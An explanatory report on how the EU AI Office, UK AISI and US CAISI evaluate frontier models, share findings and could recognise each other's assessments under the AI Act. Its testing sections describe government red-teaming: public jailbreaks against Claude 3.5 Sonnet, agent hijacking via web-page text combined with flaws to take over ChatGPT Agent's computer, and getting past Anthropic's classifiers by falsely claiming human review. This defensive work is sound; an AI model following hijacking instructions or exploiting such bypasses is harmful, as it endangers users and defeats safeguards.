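# The EU AI Office and US–UK Testing of Frontier AI Models

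## The three bodies and what it means to recognise an assessment

Three public bodies examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are testing centres. AI companies let the centres' staff try new models, often before release, but neither centre can force a company to do so. The AI Office in Brussels is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises the suppliers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Most frontier models come from a handful of American companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so all three bodies tend to be interested in the same model in the same weeks. It would save work if one body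 could rely on another's findings, but whether it can depends partly on what kind of body each one is.

### The British and American testing centres

AISI began as a taskforce inside the British government in mid-2023 and became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI risks. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to the department's ministers. According to the institute's published timeline, it had started testing models before their release by February 2024. A year later the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The new name emphasised weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, though the institute had already reported on cyber, chemical and biological tests in May 2024.

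The institute has no regulatory powers, but it is well connected. Transformer's summer 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

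The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month that the British centre was founded. It did so after an order by President Biden, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its main role was largely unchanged. It would still evaluate models, make voluntary agreements with companies and act as the industry's contact in government. But its mandate also included a diplomatic task, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The AI Act is an obvious candidate for that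 description, so the centre whose findings might be most useful to the AI Office also has the job of resisting the kind of rules that the office enforces.

The name changed again in autumn 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that, after a White House lunch with AI executives in September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its NIST page repeats the 2025 tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most of the important events happened under the earlier name, so CAISI remains the more practical label.

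CAISI formally answers to the director of NIST and, above him, the Commerce Secretary, but in practice its reporting line has been hard to follow during 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as SC Media reported, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* cited two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.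 Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, but both describe CAISI staff answering more directly to the White House. By then the centre had also stopped publishing its assessments.

CAISI has much less funding than AISI, although published comparisons differ. AP puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios probably differ because Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI in 2026, adding half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund to the same $10 million. The ratios imply an AISI budget of about $80 million from AP's figures and $90 million from Transformer's, so the two outlets seem to disagree mainly about CAISI's budget. A bill before the House Science Committee would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, about a quarter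 of either estimate for AISI.

### The AI Office

The Commission created the AI Office in January 2024, some months before the AI Act became law. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places the Office inside the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy. Its officials fill posts that the directorate already had, and its operating money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU funding scheme. The Office is therefore a department of the Commission, without the independence of a separate agency. It investigates companies, evaluates models and helps to prepare formal decisions, but the Commission adopts those decisions. The responsible commissioner is Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for technological sovereignty.

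Unlike the two testing centres, the Office can compel companies to provide documents and access to models, and has been able to do so since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum fine for not complying at 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Most of the AI Office's staff do not work on frontier models. When the Commission presented the Office's structure, Kroet (2024) reported in Euronews that it planned to have 140 people and still had to recruit about 80 of them. The Office reached 140 two years later. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, including ones for robotics, health and innovation policy, and only the AI Safety unit concentrates on frontier models. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*,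 quotes a reply by Virkkunen to a member of the European Parliament that puts the unit at more than 40 people. Press reports from the weeks around 2 August give slightly lower counts: 36 in Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 37 in tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico, and about 35 according to a researcher in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The Swedish article adds that the job will probably require more than 150 people. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes an expansion by 38 people, but that figure is so close to the unit's current size that it may describe the existing unit rather than new staff.

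Part of the difficulty is that Commission pay scales compete badly with AI salaries. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported an appointment in December 2025. In an op-ed from around the start of 2025, the German MEP Axel Voss wrote that AISI, the British institute, had over 150 staff, all working on advanced AI, while the AI Office had about 30 people assigned to implementing the AI Act. Voss was arguing for more posts in Brussels, and no newer headcount for AISI is public, but the difference he described is large.

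ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also appears in the events of 2026. It provides technical help to the Commission but is separate from the AI Office, and what a company gives to one does not automatically reach the other.

### What a frontier model assessment consists of

CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for tests before release, assessments after release and some joint research. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. AISI covers the same areas and also examines how well models act as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, and how well their safeguards hold up.

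A simple cyber test, for example, might measure whether a model could break into a company's network. The testers build a small imitation network, cut it off from the internet, leave a security flaw in one machine and hide a secret phrase on another. The model gets a command line, an instruction to find the phrase and a limit on the number of steps. A program checks whether the phrase is right. The testers repeat the run many times, because a model may succeed once and fail the next time, and then make the network harder to break into. This gives them a success rate for each level of difficulty, which they can compare with the performance of human specialists.

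Anyone who wants to judge another body's assessment needs the logs and the test design as well as the score, because a success rate doesn't show how an agent completed its tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies the evaluation of agents, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. It might make the correct booking but also make a serious mistake in the process, which only the record of its steps would reveal.

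Testers also ask for a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Companies train their public models to refuse requests for help with an attack and add filters that block suspicious exchanges. A model that refuses to start the network test scores zero, but that score does not show what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal. Testers therefore measure capability on an unguarded version, then attack the guarded one to see how much effort it takes to get past the protections. Because an unguarded model is dangerous to hand over, a company might reasonably give one to a body with secure facilities and a long working relationship with the company, but hesitate over a body with neither.

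### Documents, access, results and recognition

Contact between a company and an authority, or between two authorities, can take four forms. An authority may receive documents in which the company describes its model and the tests it has run. It may have access, meaning permission to run its own tests. It may receive results that another authority has obtained and chosen to share. And it may recognise that other authority's assessment, which means treating it as sufficient, wholly or in part, for a decision of its own. Press coverage often blurs these distinctions by calling any contact between a company and an authority "oversight" and any contact between two authorities "cooperation".

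A hypothetical Californian company gives AISI an unguarded version of its model for three weeks, and AISI finds that the model breaks into the test network in four runs out of ten. AISI tells the company and passes its findings to CAISI, which has had no access to the model. The company adds safeguards, releases the model in Europe and mentions the British test in its Model Report, the document in which signatories to the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice describe a model's risks and tests to the AI Office. AISI has now had access to the model, CAISI has AISI's results, and the AI Office has an account, written by the company it supervises, of a test whose logs it has not seen. The AI Office could still accept the British finding as sufficient on cyber risk and spend its own effort on biology, which would be partial recognition without access to the model or any exchange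 with AISI. It could also get the complete logs from AISI and still decide to test everything again.

The existing arrangements also keep sharing information separate from accepting another body's conclusions. According to AISI's summary, the agreement that the US and UK institutes signed in April 2024 provides for joint tests, shared research, shared access to models and staff exchanges. The summary includes no commitment by either side to accept the other's conclusions. In the EU, Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can ask for documents first, then evaluate the model itself if they are not enough. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on the AI Office and AISI, sorts the possible relations between the two bodies into collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. Even in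 the closest of these relations, each body could still reach its own conclusions.

Recognition is also the most demanding of the four because an assessment contains judgements as well as measurements. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that safety work involves deciding what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The paper is about companies, but the same applies to public testers. If AISI stops after three weeks because that is all the company allowed, an authority that recognises the result also accepts that time limit.

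Recognition also fits the AI Office better than it fits AISI or CAISI. The AI Office works towards legal decisions, so a foreign assessment could replace part of its own enquiry. AISI and CAISI do not license or forbid anything. They can use a European finding in their advice, but any decision that follows belongs to ministers in London or to the Commerce Department and the White House.

### Classified information

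Some of what testers know is secret by law. Governments classify information when its disclosure could harm national security. To read it, a person must have a clearance, which a government grants after a background check, and must need the information for their work. A clearance from one government does not by itself give access to another government's classified information. Under a rule called originator control, the government that produced the information decides who else may have it, and a recipient must ask before passing it on. This restriction also covers new documents that contain the information. If American intelligence officers told AISI which steps in an attack a hostile state finds difficult, and AISI designed a test around those steps, it could not send the details to the AI Office without American consent.

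Not everything works this way. NIST describes CAISI's task as leading "unclassified evaluations", although the centre also works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. An unclassified result may still be confidential, because the company has insisted on protecting its trade secrets or because the result describes a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. A security clearance does not give access to such a result, and sharing it usually requires the company's agreement.

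### The question and the rival explanations

The cases from 2024 to 2026 bear on whether American security framing and transatlantic political friction stop either side from recognising the other's assessments, or whether more ordinary causes explain most of the lack of recognition.

There is a serious argument that secrecy keeps the AI Office out. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, told AP that the Trump administration is pushing to frame model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. If secrecy is the reason, there should be findings that American or British officials wanted to share but could not, or tests that the Office missed because its staff lacked clearances. If the reason is political, there should instead be signs such as an assessment withheld, or a European request refused, because of the quarrel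 over EU regulation. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara gave a reason to expect this, warning in Dagens PS that Washington may treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests.

The other explanations do not require hostility between governments. Where testing is voluntary, a company chooses who sees its model, and it can choose the UK body over the AI Office for its own reasons. Capacity could matter just as much, since a unit of about 40 people may be unable to use access it already has. The law might also be a cause, if it gives the AI Office no clear way to rely on a foreign body's test, or does not allow the foreign body to share what a company told it in confidence.

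These causes can overlap, and a company that prefers not to share a model may well cite national security. The order of events helps distinguish them. A political dispute in the summer of 2026 cannot have caused the AI Office's lack of access that spring, and if the Office gains access while the dispute is at its worst, the dispute was probably not the main obstacle.

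## Joint government tests: the US–UK pair and the wider network

The American and British institutes agreed to work together in April 2024, about two months after the Commission created the AI Office. Their first joint tests are the best documented because the institutes published scores and technical reports. The EU has no such agreement with either institute, but it belongs to a wider international network that runs its own joint exercises.

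### The agreement of April 2024

The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary of the terms, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes "intend" to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and to share information across all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

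Under that last condition, national law protects official secrets, and the contracts protect what a company has told an institute in confidence. A company that gives AISI access to a model could therefore insist that it not share the results abroad, and the memorandum would not override that. The promise of a joint test on a publicly accessible model was also modest, since anyone can use such a model without special permission from its maker.

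The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened an office in San Francisco, which it said in May 2024 was partly to work closely with its American counterpart. When Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet that summer, it said in the model card (the document describing a new model) that AISI had tested a near-final version and shared the results with the American institute. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which quotes the card, guesses that AISI had only shallow access, because Anthropic described its techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal and, the post assumes, would have mentioned any deeper access for AISI. Even so, this was an early case of one government's institute sharing its findings about an unreleased model with another's.

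CAISI then made its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST announced that it would work closely with the British institute to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Both institutes had access to the same unreleased models, so they could test them at the same time.

### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

They did this first with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published them four weeks after it. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes tests in four domains: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. The testers asked the model questions with known answers, gave it tasks to carry out as an agent in a virtual environment, and had scientists watch it work. They also tried to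 jailbreak it by finding inputs that would make it answer requests it should refuse. They compared its scores with those of the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

The second test covered OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December, and the institutes published the results on 18 December. The test did not assess safeguards but otherwise followed the same plan, with the upgraded Sonnet added to the comparison models. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the version the institutes received had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, and they warned that a better optimised version might score higher.

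The tests were joint only in a loose sense. Each institute used its own tasks and reported its own scores. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and described the Sonnet exercise as parallel testing, and NIST called both exercises "separate but complementary" tests. The table shows each institute's scores beside those of the best comparison model in the same test.

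| Task set | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" level cyber tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model (average score) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

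In cyber, the two institutes disagreed on whether each model outperformed the best model it was compared with. The upgraded Sonnet was slightly behind on the American challenges, by a margin equal to one challenge in 40, but ahead on the British tasks. o1 beat every comparison model on the American challenges, solving three cryptography problems that no other model had solved, but trailed the best of them by ten points on the British tasks. NIST cautions that small differences may fall within the margin of error. The task sets also differed. CAISI's 40 challenges were all public, whereas AISI had written 32 of its 47 itself and reported a score for only one level of difficulty. Still, an authority that relied on a single institute's headline figure would have got a different impression of each model depending on which institute it chose.

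The published scores also changed between the two tests. On AISI's apprentice tasks, the best comparison model in December scored 46%. The comparison models were the upgraded Sonnet, which had scored 36% in November, and three older models, none of which had scored above 29%. At least one model must therefore have gained ten points or more in a month. On the American machine-learning tasks, the upgraded Sonnet scored 57% in November, but the best comparison model in December scored 49%. Sonnet was in that group, so its score fell by at least eight points. NIST's summaries don't explain either change, though a new agent design or ordinary variation between runs could.

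Only CAISI published its biology results. It found that the upgraded Sonnet performed about as well as the comparison models on multiple-choice research questions, and in most cases well below human experts. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, its scores rose and sometimes passed the experts'. o1 showed a similar pattern, with the clearest gains on DNA and protein sequencing. AISI also tested both models in biology but, in NIST's words, was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time".

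The upgraded Sonnet's safeguards did badly. CAISI got past them in most cases with public jailbreaks, and AISI found it could do so routinely with public jailbreaks and some of its own. NIST added that what counts as a harmful request is often subjective and that acceptable use differs between jurisdictions, "including between the United States and the United Kingdom". If the two closest partners cannot assume they define failure the same way, a regulator applying EU law would need to check either country's definition before adopting it.

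Both exercises produced long public reports. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) set out the methods and findings for Sonnet, including the instructions for the automated grader in the American safeguard tests, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) did the same for o1. OpenAI mentioned the institutes' work in its o1 system card but left out the results. Current models are far beyond the levels reported, but few later government tests of unreleased models have such a full public record.

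### The security work of 2025

By September 2025 the institutes had moved from measuring finished models towards finding flaws and helping companies fix them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two separate pieces of work. In one, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and visit websites for its user, and later attacked the released version. In July it found two security flaws. Its staff at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an agent wrongly follows instructions in text it reads on a web page or in a file. The complete attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one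 business day.

AISI meanwhile tested the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 against biological misuse. From May, it looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The teams met about once a week, and AISI repeated its attacks as OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. This work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, AISI judged that a universal attack on the complete system required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings during its development that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

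The two institutes' work with Anthropic overlapped more. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that each institute tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. Government testers found, for example, that a request could get past the filters if it falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed the content. Another jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of patching the single fault. Anthropic gave the institutes models with protections ranging from none to the full set, the classifiers' scores in real time, and descriptions of how the safeguards worked.

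Much less of this work became public than in 2024. Most of the detail comes from the two companies, which described their own defences in general terms and gave few numbers. The institutes published only short statements. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says that CAISI completed its evaluations in partnership with AISI and refers readers to the companies' posts, as does UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Withholding detail makes sense when a report would explain how to get round a safeguard, but it leaves outside authorities with only the companies' word for how serious the flaws were and how well the repairs worked.

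CAISI worked on ChatGPT Agent a month after Lutnick told it to resist foreign regulation, so the change in US policy evidently did not end cooperation with the British.

### The company agreements of May 2026

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in a notice that is no longer on its website. A press-wire copy of NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* shows that the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Companies "frequently" gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements "support testing in classified environments".

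A classified environment is a set of rooms and computers that a government has approved for secret material. Testers there can use information that they could not load onto an ordinary machine, such as details of a weapon's design or of a flaw that an intelligence agency has found in foreign software. They may need such information just to judge whether a model has correctly filled in a missing step in making a weapon.

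The announcement does not make clear whether any classified test has happened, since an agreement can "support" such testing merely by allowing for it. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went further and reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments". The contracts are not public, and DeepLearning.AI's *US to evaluate upcoming models* notes that the administration disclosed neither the details nor any controls it might impose on a model because of a test result.

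Other agencies take part through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce that CAISI chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* dates it to November 2024, under President Biden, so it predates the Trump administration's emphasis on security. Its first members included the Defense Department with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service; the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies belonged. Members develop tests and assess risks jointly, covering nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. DeepLearning.AI describes TRAINS as the body that will evaluate the companies' models, but CAISI's announcement says only that evaluators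 from across government "may participate" in its tests and that they regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

Microsoft signed with AISI as well and announced both agreements together in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. The American agreement covers adversarial tests, which look for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a model, and the development of shared datasets and procedures for these tests. The British agreement covers research on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. Microsoft writes about national security in general terms but doesn't mention classified testing with either institute. The post seems to describe two separate research programmes, and it doesn't promise that a test by one institute will spare Microsoft a test by the other.

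### How much of the cooperation is secret

The public record only partly supports the common description of US–UK testing as "security-cleared" cooperation, which implies that taking part requires a clearance.

The only element that an official source documents as classified is the provision in CAISI's May 2026 agreements, which are between the American government and American companies. CAISI's announcement mentions no foreign partner, and the TRAINS members that NIST names are all American agencies.

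The 2024 tests were largely open. Experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped CAISI with the cyber tests of o1. Such experts normally hold clearances but can also do unclassified work, and in this case the challenges were public and the scores came out within two weeks of the model's release. To repeat the American cyber tests, the AI Office would have needed early access to the model and competent engineers, but not security clearances for its staff. In late 2024 it had neither an agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic nor the power to compel them to give access.

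AISI's unpublished biology findings may be classified, or AISI may have judged them too dangerous to publish. The safeguard details of 2025 were sensitive but not necessarily classified. OpenAI and Anthropic both described in public blog posts how they had given the institutes models with safeguards removed. They did so under voluntary agreements, and neither company presented a classified setting as a condition. Trust in the testers and a working relationship of a year or more both mattered. OpenAI spoke of "allied governments" with expertise in national security, and Anthropic praised the institutes' knowledge of intelligence analysis. A security background therefore probably made the institutes more attractive partners, but this does not show that the law required one.

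AISI's links with British intelligence mostly involve people and advice. Its director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. It has also had an advisory board of national security and machine-learning leaders since its first eleven weeks. These connections give AISI access to specialists who know how attackers operate and make it easier for AISI to handle any secret material it receives, but they do not show that any particular test was classified.

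It is not known whether AISI sees CAISI's classified results. It plausibly does, because British and American intelligence agencies have exchanged secret material for decades and the 2024 memorandum provides for broad information sharing. But the memorandum's legal and contractual limits still apply, so AISI would need American consent and probably the company's as well. Neither CAISI's announcement nor Microsoft's addresses this. If AISI does receive classified results, originator control would stop it from passing them to Brussels on its own authority, and secrecy would then be an obstacle for the AI Office. If it doesn't, even the two institutes that work most closely together don't share all their results.

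Britain's position also depends on the goodwill of companies. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI's pre-release testing, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

### The International Network and its exercises

The EU's main forum for joint testing with the UK and the US is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In its mission statement, the network described its members as "technical organisations" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), a term that doesn't quite fit the AI Office.

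Its first exercise was meant to teach the teams how to run the same test in several places. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had released for anyone to download, on public sets of questions in school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. The teams recorded every choice of settings and prompts. NIST acknowledged that some of these benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but that hardly mattered for this purpose.

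The second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders and the European Commission among the other participants. It does not list the United States. The Trump administration is unlikely to be the reason, because it had been in office for only three weeks when the results came out, although the United States could have withdrawn at a late stage.

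The third exercise, with results in July 2025, was the most useful for the AI Office. It tested agents and had two parts. Singapore led the first, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information and used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The agents often behaved unsafely. Even in its best language, the stronger model passed only about 57% of the tasks. Two other models judged the results and disagreed with human reviewers in roughly a quarter of cases, so UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* concludes that such judges cannot yet reliably replace people.

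AISI led the second part, on cyber. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that three members, the AI Office, AISI and Australia, ran the tests. All three started from the same set-up, giving two open-source models tasks from two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. Each then changed settings such as the token limit, the instructions, the tools or the randomness of the model's output to see which changes affected the score.

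Some of the results would help anyone judging a company's test report. Doubling the token limit produced almost no further successes with these models, but the testers warned that a low limit could make a more capable model look weaker than it is. More randomness lowered one model's score and hardly affected the other's. The testers also found faults in the test environment in 13 to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so these faults may explain part of the models' apparent weakness. The AI Office joined four other members in reading the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agents did. Its staff therefore practised, with the same set-up as the British institute, on the kind of evidence they would need to check someone else's assessment.

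In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as both institutes had done earlier that year. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would become its coordinator. The decision followed a meeting in San Diego that CAISI hosted, so the US was still involved. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI says it takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values" and will continue to advocate for US interests there.

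The United States was still listed as a member when the network met in Seoul later in 2026. There the members completed their first guide to good practice, which builds on an existing NIST document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). American methods thus continue to reach the AI Office through the network, despite the quarrel over regulation. However, the United States took part in the first joint testing exercise but is not listed as a participant in the second or third.

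None of these exercises amounts to recognition, because no member promised to accept another's findings, and the organisers did not intend recognition. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the third exercise, states that results and capabilities were "not the primary focus". The report identifies models only by letter, so the AI Office could not use the scores in a decision about a particular company. The models in the cyber tests were open ones that the AI Office could have downloaded and tested alone. Taking part gave it no access to an unreleased model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

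The exercises could make recognition easier later, because an authority can rely on a foreign test more safely if it knows how the testers work. But the network has not settled how much its members should tell each other. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed what evaluators should and should not share as an unresolved question. The Canadian institute later proposed openness about aims and methods, with exceptions for jailbreak details and for data on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The exceptions are sensible, but they cover much of what the AI Office would need to see to accept a British or American finding on those risks.

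## What the AI Office receives under the AI Act

The joint exercises taught the AI Office's staff how to read a test record, but the Office learns most of what it knows about a particular company's model from documents the company writes. The AI Act requires every provider (a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) to keep such documents. Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to hand over considerably more, on a schedule.

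### How a model gets systemic-risk status

The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act uses this term for a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could do widespread harm in the EU, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights. According to *Article 51* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model gets this status if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and the size and quality of the training data.

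Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act uses training computation as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach this threshold in about 29 days. A company knows the number in advance, but it is a crude guide to danger because a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation. The Commission can change the threshold as methods improve.

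Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of a passage from the Act's preamble, explains that companies can know in advance because training takes a lot of planning and they allocate the computing power beforehand. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines made explicit that a notification may fall due before training is complete, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The notification includes an estimate of the computation, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The AI Office can therefore learn that a model is coming months before its release, but not yet what the model can do.

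A provider may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as one with systemic risk. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can give the model that classification once it learns of the model. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

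### What the law itself requires

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out four duties for the providers of these models. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, and assess and reduce any systemic risks at EU level. They must report serious incidents without undue delay, and they must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyber-attacks.

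The European Commission's *Article 53* adds duties for providers of all general-purpose models, including keeping technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty unless they have systemic risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) sets the minimum content of the documentation, which includes the computation used, the training time and the energy consumption. Providers of models with systemic risk must also include a detailed description of their evaluation strategies and results.

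Companies have to give this documentation to the AI Office only "upon request", so under the Act alone, a company would send only the notification and any incident reports without being asked. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

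### The framework and the Model Report

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's general duties for systemic-risk models into ten commitments. Every signatory with such a model must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Following the Code counts in a company's favour but does not prove that it complies with the Act.

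A signatory first writes a framework describing how it manages these risks across all its models. The framework divides each risk into measurable tiers, including at least one beyond what the current model can do, and sets out the safeguards each tier would require. A tier for cyber risk might begin, for example, when a model can break into a small company's network without help. The signatory also estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. Its management must sign off on the framework within four weeks of the signatory notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of the sign-off.

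The Model Report covers a single model, or several closely related ones, and is the most informative document the Office receives. The company describes the model's design and training and supplies the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user writes anything. It must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and say what conditions would invalidate that justification. It must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders had a say. If the White House had persuaded a company to delay a release, the AI Office should learn of it from this report.

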